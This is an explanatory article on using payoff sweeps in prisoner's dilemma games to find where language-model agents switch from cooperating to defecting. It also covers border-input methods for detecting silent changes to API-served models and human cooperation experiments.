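# Payoff Sweeps and Switching-Point Designs for Telling Similar AI Agents Apart

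## Why models that play alike can still differ

Two large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may make the same choice in a standard game but need different incentives to change it. Researchers can look for such differences with a payoff sweep, a series of games that are identical except for the value of one payoff. The sweep locates each model's switching point, the payoff at which it changes its choice. Researchers can use sweeps to compare models acting as agents that bargain, buy or share resources on someone's behalf, often with another model on the other side.

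### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game for studying cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's move, whether to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe the game, and the letters here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common version has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

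| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

A player facing a cooperator gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The dilemma is that two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

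The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these payoffs as ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. On that reading, a game with T = 3.1 and a game with T = 50 are the same game, and the argument for defecting is equally strong in both. But an agent that cares about anything besides its own points may well cooperate in the first and defect in the second. A payoff sweep depends on this possibility and uses the sizes of the payoffs, which the ordinal description omits.

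It also matters whether the players will meet again. In a one-shot game they choose once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. In a repeated game each can respond to what the other did before, so cooperating now may lead the other player to cooperate in the next round. A known last round weakens this incentive. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so a player who cares only about points defects there. Both players can foresee that, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same argument, called backward induction, runs back to round one. People and many language models do not follow it all the way.

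### One payoff table gives nearly everyone the same score

Recent models mostly defect in the one-shot game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt used neutral labels for the two actions, and each model gave a probability for each action instead of naming one, so it could express even a slight leaning toward cooperation. All but one defected in all four games, most often 100% of the time. The exception was the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer set of nine models. Eight defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o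 was again the exception.

Some of this uniformity comes from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own total points, and given that goal, defecting is the correct answer. The result shows that the models can recognize a dominant action, but it doesn't rank the models that defected, because they all have the same score.

Play becomes less uniform when the game is repeated. When Tewolde and colleagues had the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 1.10 to 1.77, on a scale where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 2. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) cooperated at least as much as a typical human player.

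Other models cooperate in most or all rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares humans with several models over many rounds. Humans cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, while Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87% in both conditions and Qwen cooperated in every round. A cooperation rate of 100% is as uninformative as a rate of 0%, because two models that always cooperate at one payoff table may start defecting at very different temptation payoffs.

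### Where models converge and where they diverge

The widest comparison so far suggests that cooperation is the right place to look for differences. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance.

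The models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices, and between 0.54 and 0.90 on games of strategic depth, which reward thinking several steps ahead. Affonso summarizes the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Scores on an index of competitiveness, drawn from auctions and similar contests, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38.

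Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold divergence, but the ratio is that large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. Measured from the second-lowest rate, GPT-5 Mini's 6.3%, it would be about 11. The coefficient of variation is a fairer comparison. Calculated from the 25 cooperation rates that Affonso lists, it is about 0.5, still several times the figure for either coordination or strategic depth.

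The opponents differed as well. Nine of the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against scripted strategies such as "always defect" or tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), with one trial for each combination. The other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other. This could matter a great deal for a model that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its average depends heavily on which opponents it faced. In the first round, when there was no earlier move to respond to, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4%, so the two models differ even without the influence of their opponents' moves.

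An average cooperation rate is a poor way to tell more similar models apart, because it can hide differences in how they respond when incentives change. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same average rate, 70.4% and 69.0%. But in the tenth round, when defection has no later consequences, Opus 4.5 still cooperated 56.3% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 32.2%.

A pooled rate can also hide differences across payoffs. Affonso's ten cooperation games included four prisoner's dilemmas. Three of them had R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with T at 5, 6 and 7, which is close to a small payoff sweep. (The fourth lowered T to 4 but also raised P to 2.) But the rate that Affonso reports for each model pools all four with public goods games and other dilemmas, so readers cannot tell from it how a model responded as the temptation grew.

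In a smaller study, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) play five games against each other. In Colonel Blotto, a contest in which players divide their forces among battlefields, average scores fell between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, they ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. Cournot is a game of market competition, so competition alone does not make models play alike. In Cournot, unlike Blotto, both players can profit by holding back, and the models differed in whether they did so. The Llama and Qwen models mostly produced aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back. This fits Affonso's result if what matters is whether restraint can benefit both sides, but two games are thin evidence for that.

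Models from the same family can also behave differently. In the game of Chicken, two players head toward each other, and each chooses to swerve or dare. Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared.

### Choice curves and switching points

To compare models that give the same answer at one payoff table, an experimenter has to vary the table and see how the answer changes. The experimenter keeps R, P and S fixed, raises T step by step, and records how often the agent cooperates at each value. Plotting the probability of cooperating against T gives the agent's choice curve.

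A typical curve starts near 100% on the left, where defecting gains little. It then slides down in an S shape and flattens out near 0% on the right, where the temptation is large. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic function:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(k(T − T*)))

T* is the switching point, or threshold. When T equals T*, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 1/2. As T rises past T*, the exponent goes from negative to positive and the probability falls from above 1/2 to below it. Moving T* shifts the whole curve left or right without changing its shape.

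The other number, k, is the steepness. At the switching point the curve falls at a rate of k/4 per point of T, so with k = 4 the probability drops by about 10 percentage points for each 0.1 added to T. An agent with a very large k switches abruptly from always cooperating to always defecting, while one with a small k mixes the two over a wide range of T. Kundu and colleagues found models of both kinds when they varied how similar a model believed its partner to be.

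Suppose two invented agents, A and B, play a game with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Agent A switches at T* = 3.9 and agent B at T* = 4.2, and both have k = 4. The threshold gap, the difference between their switching points, is 0.3 points. Both switching points lie above R, where defecting dominates, so neither agent is simply maximizing its own points. An agent's exact switching point depends on what else it weighs, such as the other player's payoff.

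At the common value T = 5, the exponent for A is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, which gives a cooperation rate of 1.2%. For B it is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which gives 3.9%. Anyone who ran the standard game would call both defectors. If each agent played ten times, there would be a 59% chance that neither ever cooperated, and their records would be identical. The agents also look alike at a very low temptation such as T = 3.1, where A cooperates 96.1% of the time and B 98.8%, so both look like cooperators.

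Even an exact cooperation rate at T = 5 would not show which agent has the higher threshold, because one rate determines only the product k(T − T*), and many pairs of k and T* give the same product. For example, an agent with T* = 4.45 and k = 8 cooperates 1.2% of the time at T = 5, exactly as often as A and less often than B, even though it has a higher threshold than either.

GPT-4o's cooperation rate of about one half is ambiguous in this way. The payoffs may happen to be at the model's switching point, or the model may choose more or less at random whatever the payoffs are, which would make k close to zero. Tewolde and colleagues saw examples of GPT-4o recognizing that an action was dominant and randomizing anyway to "stay unpredictable". That favors the second explanation, but confirming it would require testing the model at other payoffs.

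An experimenter can find a switching point in three ways. In a fixed sweep, the agent plays the game many times at each of several preset values of T, and the experimenter fits a curve to the results. In a multiple price list, the agent faces an ordered set of two-option choices in which one option improves row by row, and the switching point lies between the row where the agent changes its answer and the row before it. In an adaptive search, the agent's latest answers determine the next value of T, so most questions fall close to the switching point.

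## Why small differences show most near indifference

The 0.3-point gap between agents A and B barely shows at T = 5, where their cooperation rates differ by 2.7 percentage points. At T = 4.05, halfway between their switching points, A cooperates 35.4% of the time and B 64.6%, a difference of 29 points. The difference shrinks again at lower temptations:

| T | A cooperates | B cooperates | Difference (points, rounded) |
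|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 96.1% | 98.8% | 3 |
| 3.6 | 76.9% | 91.7% | 15 |
| 3.9 | 50.0% | 76.9% | 27 |
| 4.05 | 35.4% | 64.6% | 29 |
| 4.2 | 23.1% | 50.0% | 27 |
| 4.5 | 8.3% | 23.1% | 15 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 3 |

### The slope of the choice curve

Small differences between agents show most near indifference because the choice curve is steepest there. On a logistic curve with steepness k, the probability p of cooperating falls at a rate of k·p(1 − p) per point of T. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If two agents have the same steepness and their thresholds differ by a small amount δ, their probabilities of cooperating differ by about k·p(1 − p)·δ.

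At T = 4.05, an agent halfway between A and B would cooperate half the time, so the formula gives 4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 30 points. At T = 5, the same agent would cooperate 2.2% of the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.021 and the formula gives 2.6 points. Both results are close to the exact differences.

Choices near 50% also vary more from one sample to the next, which reduces this advantage somewhat. The standard deviation of a single two-way choice is the square root of p(1 − p). Dividing the difference by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives k²δ²·p(1 − p), which still peaks at p = 1/2. For A and B, this value is about 13 times as large at T = 4.05 as at T = 5, so telling them apart at T = 4.05 takes roughly a thirteenth as many model calls.

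### Border inputs

Research on monitoring commercial models has produced a more general version of this result. A company that serves a model through an API (an interface that lets other programs send it prompts) can change the model without telling its users. An outside monitor can send the same prompts every day, but a small change leaves most answers the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for the prompts on which a small change shows most. It calls these prompts border inputs. On a border input, two or more tokens (the words or word fragments that a model outputs) are tied or nearly tied as the most likely output.

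A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Before converting them, it divides the logits by the sampling temperature, written τ to distinguish it from the temptation T, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the first is a logistic function of the difference between their logits, with steepness 1/τ. This is the same curve as an agent's choice curve, but with a logit difference on the horizontal axis instead of a payoff.

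Chauvin and colleagues asked how well the best possible statistical test could detect a small change to a model's parameters from samples of its first output token. For a given size of change and number of samples, they proved that the answer depends on one signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣ(p)Jh

Here h is the direction of the change in the parameters. J is the matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter, so Jh is the resulting shift in the logits. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of the output token, which depends only on the token probabilities. With two tokens, the expression reduces to

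SNR² = p(1 − p) · d²/τ²

where d is the shift in the difference between the two logits. This has the same form as k²δ²·p(1 − p) for the two agents.

The main theorem shows that as the temperature τ approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, and even the best test cannot detect a small change. This happens because the probabilities of the other tokens shrink exponentially, which outweighs the growth of 1/τ². If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the ratio grows without limit. In a two-way tie, for example, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while 1/τ² keeps rising. As τ drops from 1 to 0.1, the factor p(1 − p)/τ² falls from 0.20 to 0.005 when two logits differ by 1, but rises from 0.25 to 25 when they tie. The exception is a change that moves all the tied logits by the same amount, which almost no direction of change does.

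The same thing happens in a payoff sweep. Suppose that A and B each answer with a single token and have a steepness k of 4 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises k to 16 without moving either switching point. At T = 4.05, A would then cooperate 8% of the time and B 92%. But at T = 4.5, the difference would fall from 15 points to less than 1. At zero temperature, the agents would give opposite answers at every T between 3.9 and 4.2 and identical answers everywhere else. A low temperature therefore makes the agents easier to tell apart if the experimenter already knows roughly where the switching points are, and harder otherwise.

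The theorem deals only with the first output token, so it does not cover the many models that write out their reasoning before they choose. In these models, randomness can enter at any step of the reasoning, and changing the temperature may affect the switching point as well as the steepness.

### How the monitoring method works

Chauvin and colleagues used the theorem to build a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). "Black-box" means the monitor has access only to the model's text output.

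The monitor first searches for border inputs by sending many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border inputs. A fourth sample would catch more of them, but Chauvin and colleagues calculate that the extra sampling is worthwhile only if more than 75% of the candidates are border inputs.

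Next, the monitor samples each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. To check for a change later, it samples the same inputs again and compares the two sets of answers. In the simplest version of the test, any answer that appears in only one set counts as a change. This works because a small change to the model usually breaks the tie between two answers, and one of them disappears. But the test needs enough new samples. With only three, an unchanged input that splits evenly between two answers would set off a false alarm a quarter of the time.

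In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used a graded score instead. They took five border inputs, sampled each three times, and averaged the total variation distance between the old and new answers. This distance runs from 0, when the two sets have the same mix of answers, to 1, when they have no answers in common. A prompt that goes from an even split between two answers to only one of them scores 0.5.

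### Results on altered models and live services

The first test used TinyChange, a benchmark from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). TinyChange alters open-weight models by further training (fine-tuning), deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise, in amounts from tiny to drastic. The newer study applied it to nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

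Chauvin and colleagues report that B3IT scored 0.90 for $2.20 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing black-box method, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of longer responses. It scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year, roughly 30 times as much, to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

Border inputs matter less if the provider reports token probabilities, because the weakness of questions far from a tie comes from sampling. The log-odds of cooperating differ by 1.2 between A and B at every T, so an experimenter who could read the probabilities directly would see the gap anywhere on the curve. The 2025 study used reported probabilities to detect changes with the one-letter prompt "x", at an estimated 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many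 providers, returned them. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that, in one case, the provider Together AI had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model twice its size. The other seven changes lack such direct confirmation, so the live test doesn't yield an error rate, but it does show that border inputs are common and cheap to monitor.

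Border inputs carry over poorly between endpoints, especially endpoints serving different models. Chauvin and colleagues compared the odds that a prompt is a border input on one endpoint when it is one on another with the odds when it is not. The ratio of these odds was 2.40 for endpoints serving the same model through different providers and 1.07 for endpoints serving different models, where 1 would mean no relationship. An experimenter running payoff sweeps should likewise expect to locate each model's switching point separately. This is easier than B3IT's search because T is an ordered scale. If an agent always cooperates at T = 3.5, the experimenter can try a higher temptation next, whereas a prompt that fails to produce a tie doesn't indicate which prompt to try next.

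Even 2.40 is modest for endpoints that should be serving the same model. The search misses some border inputs, which weakens the relationship, and differences in how providers run the model probably do too.

### What else can tip a near-tie

Near indifference, the slope that magnifies a difference in disposition also magnifies every other small influence on the choice. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this for computing noise by running the same prompts 50 times on four models and four types of chip, changing only which other prompts the chip was processing at the same time. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

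The noise arises because servers process several prompts together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects how the sums round. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token predictions of a small Qwen model, computed alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, all among the 1,405 predictions in which the two highest logits were within 0.05 of each other. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 320 changes with the 16-bit format bfloat16, 45 with the more precise float16, and none with 32-bit numbers.

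These measurements give a rough idea of how far batch noise could move a switching point. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the disturbances to the logit difference were no larger than 0.375. For an agent that answers with one token and has k = 4, a shift of that size moves the switching point by 0.375/4, or about 0.09 points of T. Noise of this size could not explain the 0.3-point gap between A and B, but it could explain a gap of 0.05 points.

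That limit doesn't hold for models that reason before answering. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. On a different hardware setup, "know" was more likely, and the two responses diverged from there. Across 12 setups, all at zero temperature, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. In a game, a near-tie early in the reasoning could change the final choice even if one option has nearly all the probability by the time the model answers.

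Providers can also change a model's behavior by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score answers so that a system can pick the better one. Quantizing to 4 bits changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices between two answers, mostly where the original scores had been close. One model changed 119 of its 2,985 choices, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 choices got worse and 59 got better. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that for the closest calls, those with a margin below 0.1, quantization changed 47% of token choices in one model and 51% in another. An agent and its quantized copy could therefore look like different agents at T = 4.05 and like the same agent at T = 5.

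*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers apply their own temperature scaling and default system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). A temperature difference has little effect on the cooperation rate at the switching point. If a provider doubled the temperature for a one-token version of agent A, k would halve to 2, and A would still cooperate half the time at T = 3.9. But at T = 5, its cooperation rate would rise from 1.2% to 10%, above B's 3.9%, so A would wrongly appear more cooperative than B. A system prompt is a bigger problem because it can move the switching point itself, as can a change in the game's wording.

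A test near a tie cannot distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates. Chauvin and colleagues state this limitation of their method in the 2025 study, and it also applies to B3IT and to a payoff sweep that finds two different switching points.

An experimenter can at least measure the size of the unwanted effects. Before testing the effect of batching, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every sequence twice under identical conditions and confirmed that nothing changed. In a payoff sweep, an experimenter can similarly measure the same model twice, preferably through two providers, and distrust any gap between models that is no larger than the gap between those two measurements. Sweeping both models over the same few days also helps. The 2025 study found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, so two sweeps run six months apart may not be testing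 the same system, even if the model's name has stayed the same.

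## Choosing the payoff to vary and predicting the switch

An experimenter can vary any of the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, but what they learn from the switching point depends on which one they vary. A simple model of an agent that sometimes cooperates illustrates this. The model describes the agent with two numbers, one for how much it cares about the other player's points and one for how likely it thinks the other player is to cooperate.

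### Deriving the switching point

Suppose an agent values an outcome at its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's payoff. An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, and one with *a* = 1 values the other player's payoff as much as its own. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) applies this model to the one-shot game. The agent also believes that the other player will cooperate with probability *q*.

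If the agent cooperates and the other player does too, both get R, which the agent values at (1 + a)R. If the other player defects, the agent gets S and the other player gets T, for a value of S + aT. Defecting gives the agent T + aS against a cooperator and (1 + a)P against a defector. The expected values are therefore

cooperating: q(1 + a)R + (1 − q)(S + aT)

defecting: q(T + aS) + (1 − q)(1 + a)P

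At the switching point they are equal. Setting S = 0 and solving for T gives

T* = (1 + a)(qR − (1 − q)P) / (q − (1 − q)a)

An agent that never made mistakes would cooperate at every T below T* and defect at every T above it. The logistic choice curve adds randomness around the same point.

If the agent is sure that the other player will cooperate, q is 1 and the formula simplifies to T* = (1 + a)R, or 3(1 + a) when R = 3. Agent A, with a switching point of 3.9, then has a = 0.3, and agent B, with 4.2, has a = 0.4. At T = 4.2, B gains 1.2 points by defecting on a cooperator, and the other player loses 3. B is indifferent because its gain equals the other player's loss weighted by a, which is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

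The formula holds only while its denominator is positive. Raising T increases the agent's gain from exploiting a cooperator, but it also increases the other player's gain from exploiting the agent, which an altruistic agent counts as a benefit. If the agent cares enough about the other player and expects a defection, the second effect is larger, and raising T makes the agent more willing to cooperate. For example, an agent with a = 0.4 and q = 0.2 would cooperate at every T above 3, so a sweep over that range would show no switch.

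### One switching point, many explanations

A sweep of T produces one switching point, but the model has two unknowns. B's switching point of 4.2 follows from a = 0.4 and q = 1, and it also follows from q = 0.5 and a of about 0.355. The table shows the weight a that each switching point implies under three beliefs, with a third agent that switches at 4.4:

| Belief q | A, T* = 3.9 | B, T* = 4.2 | Third agent, T* = 4.4 |
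|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 0.75 | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.419 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.375 |

If B is certain of cooperation and the third agent thinks it only 50% likely, B is the more altruistic of the two (0.400 against 0.375) despite its lower switching point.

A and B are easier to rank, because their switching points lie on opposite sides of T = 4. At that value, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does, so the agent's belief has no effect on its choice. Hashidate proves that belief has no effect whenever T − R = P − S. At T = 4, an agent cooperates if its weight a is above 1/3 and defects if it is below. B cooperates there and A defects, so under this model B must have the larger weight, whatever either agent believes. The size of the difference is still uncertain, because it is 0.1 if both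 agents are sure the other player will cooperate and 0.03 if both put the chance at 50%.

An agent's beliefs about the other player have opposite effects below and above T = 4. Below it, defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector, so an agent that expects cooperation is more willing to cooperate. Above it, defecting gains more against a cooperator, so the same expectation makes the agent less willing to cooperate. Hashidate shows that expectations can be self-fulfilling below T = 4. In one example, the same payoffs and distribution of altruism support both an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and one in which nobody does. Two copies of one language model could have different switching points if their prompts describe the other player differently.

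Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) raise the same problem for language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They note that a model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it expects something in return, or because it predicts its opponent badly. Their method estimates a model's preferences together with its decision-making flaws, such as short-sighted planning, repeating earlier moves and random errors, so that a flaw isn't mistaken for a preference.

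### Separating altruism from belief

Sweeping T at two different values of P can separate a from q. The punishment payoff matters only if the other player might defect, so an agent with q = 1 has the same switching point at any P. Lowering P from 1 to 0.5 leaves B's switching point at 4.2 if B has q = 1, but raises it to 5.25 if B has q = 0.5 and a = 0.355.

The experimenter can also calculate q from the two sweeps. In the formula, P appears only in the factor qR − (1 − q)P, so dividing one switching point by the other cancels everything that involves a. Here the ratio is 5.25/4.2 = 1.25, so q must be 0.5. The experimenter can then solve for a using either switching point. This assumes that the agent's belief stays the same when P changes.

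Another way is to tell the agent that the other player has already cooperated. This makes q equal to 1, so the switching point gives the value of a directly. Economists call this version the sequential prisoner's dilemma. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 138 online workers and 152 students each played eight of these games with different payoffs. For each game, participants stated what they would do if the first player cooperated and if the first player defected.

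Depending on the game, between 27% and 48% of participants were conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if the first player does. More than 70% changed their strategy at least once over the eight games, so a label such as "conditional cooperator" or "free rider" describes a person's strategy in a particular game. People were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less, and when it would reduce the other player's payoff more.

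Baader and colleagues point out that selfish people who sometimes choose at random could produce a similar pattern, so they ran a second experiment with 64 games, enough to estimate each person's randomness and concern for others separately. Of those who moved second, 66% put a significantly positive weight on the other player's payoff. Another 12% always responded to cooperation by taking the larger payoff for themselves, and 6% always cooperated. A payoff sweep can also distinguish selfishness with random errors from concern for others. If the other player has already cooperated, a selfish agent that makes random errors cooperates 50% of the time at T = R, where the two actions pay it the same, so these errors don't explain a switching point well above R.

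The sequential game has its own drawback, because an agent may give more weight to a player who has just cooperated. To check for this, the experimenter can also ask what the agent would do if the other player had defected. With a = 0.4, cooperating with a known defector is worth 0.4T and defecting is worth 1.4, so a simply altruistic agent would cooperate at any T above 3.5. If an agent defects against a known defector at those values of T, but cooperates with a cooperator up to T = 4.2, it is responding to what the other player did, and no single value of a describes it.

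A weight measured in such a controlled setting may also fail to predict behavior elsewhere. Abels and colleagues gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences and had them play three social dilemmas. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but a model fitted to play in one dilemma still predicted play in the others somewhat. An experimenter who wants to know how agents behave when both players choose at once should therefore run that version too.

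Asking the agent what it expects the other player to do takes less effort than either method, but the answers may be unreliable. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,609 online workers in which the two actions were randomly labeled A and B. Most participants seem to have expected the other player to choose A, whether A meant cooperating or defecting.

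### What changes when one payoff changes

Researchers who study human cooperation often describe a game with indices calculated from its payoffs. The names RISK, TEMPT and EFF come from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a statistical analysis of earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments. The example values are for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Index | Formula | Example | Payoffs that affect it |
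|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT (temptation) | (T − R)/T | 0.40 | T, R |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | 1.00 | P, S |
| EFF (efficiency) | (R − P)/R | 0.67 | R, P |
| Normalized gain | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1.00 | T, R, P |
| Normalized loss | (P − S)/(R − P) | 0.50 | R, P, S |
| K-index | (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.40 | T, R, P, S |

TEMPT and normalized gain measure the incentive to defect against a cooperator. RISK and normalized loss measure the incentive to defect against a defector. EFF measures how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection, and the K-index measures that benefit relative to the full range of payoffs. A higher K-index should mean more cooperation.

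Because most payoffs enter several formulas, changing one payoff often changes several incentives at once. In an experiment that Hashidate describes, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of 1, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. The cooperation rate rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and then 60%. This is close to a payoff sweep on people, but raising R both makes mutual cooperation more valuable and reduces the temptation to defect, so the result doesn't show which mattered. In *When is the risk of cooperation worth taking?*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) varied only P, which changes both RISK and EFF.

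The problem is worse when two payoffs change together, as in Affonso's "mild" prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4 and P = 2. The higher P halves EFF from 0.67 to 0.33. The game's K-index is 0.25, lower than the 0.29 of the "harsh" version with T = 7 and P = 1, so by that measure cooperation is harder in the mild game. In the altruism model, which game is harder depends on what the agent believes the other player will do. An agent certain that the other player will cooperate needs an altruism weight of 0.33 to cooperate in the mild game and 1.33 in the harsh one. If it thinks the other player is only 50% likely to cooperate, it needs 0.60 in the mild game and 0.56 in the harsh one.

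T is usually the best payoff to vary because it changes only the incentive to exploit a cooperator, leaving RISK and EFF unchanged. However, as described above, an altruistic agent that expects a defection cooperates more as T rises. Varying R or P avoids this reversal but changes more than one incentive. In the altruism model, raising R never makes cooperation less attractive and raising P never makes it more attractive, whatever the agent believes.

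S also affects only one of Mengel's indices, but it is a poor choice of payoff to vary. Raising S encourages cooperation by improving a cooperator's payoff against a defector, but it also discourages cooperation by reducing the harm that defecting does to a cooperator. These effects cancel at q = 1/(1 + a), so changing S would make no difference for an agent with a = 0.4 that expects the other player to cooperate with a probability of about 71%.

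### What changes human cooperation

Gächter and colleagues tested the three incentives separately in a series of experiments with 1,993 people. In a preliminary experiment, 62 students each played 15 one-shot games. Cooperation rates ranged from 37% to 77%, and a 0.1 increase in EFF was associated with a 4-percentage-point increase in cooperation. Neither RISK nor TEMPT had a statistically significant effect. However, few of the 15 games differed in only one index.

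The next experiment fixed this with eight games that combined low and high values of each index. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S took four values chosen to keep RISK at either 0.55 or 0.90. The participants were 162 students and 160 online workers. They played all eight games without learning the results until the end, and estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate.

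An increase of 0.1 in TEMPT lowered cooperation by 4.1 percentage points among students and 5.1 among online workers. The same increase in EFF raised it by 2.5 and 1.5 points. RISK again had no significant effect.

The last experiment used the same eight games, but each of its 1,609 online workers played only one of them. The effect of EFF remained, at 1.8 points for each 0.1, while that of TEMPT fell to a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. The next table shows the same pattern in the average cooperation rates, calculated from the rates that Gächter and colleagues list for each game:

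| Change, in percentage points | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The last experiment reversed the main conclusion. An early version of the paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), reports that temptation has the largest effect. The next version, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021), includes only the 15-game and eight-game experiments and recommends limiting temptation as the most effective way to promote cooperation. The 2024 version adds the one-game experiment and instead recommends increasing the benefit of mutual cooperation.

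Even the earlier ranking depended on how one compares the indices. TEMPT had the larger effect per 0.1 change in the index, but the games varied EFF by 0.40 and TEMPT by only 0.21. Over those ranges, EFF had a slightly larger effect on the students.

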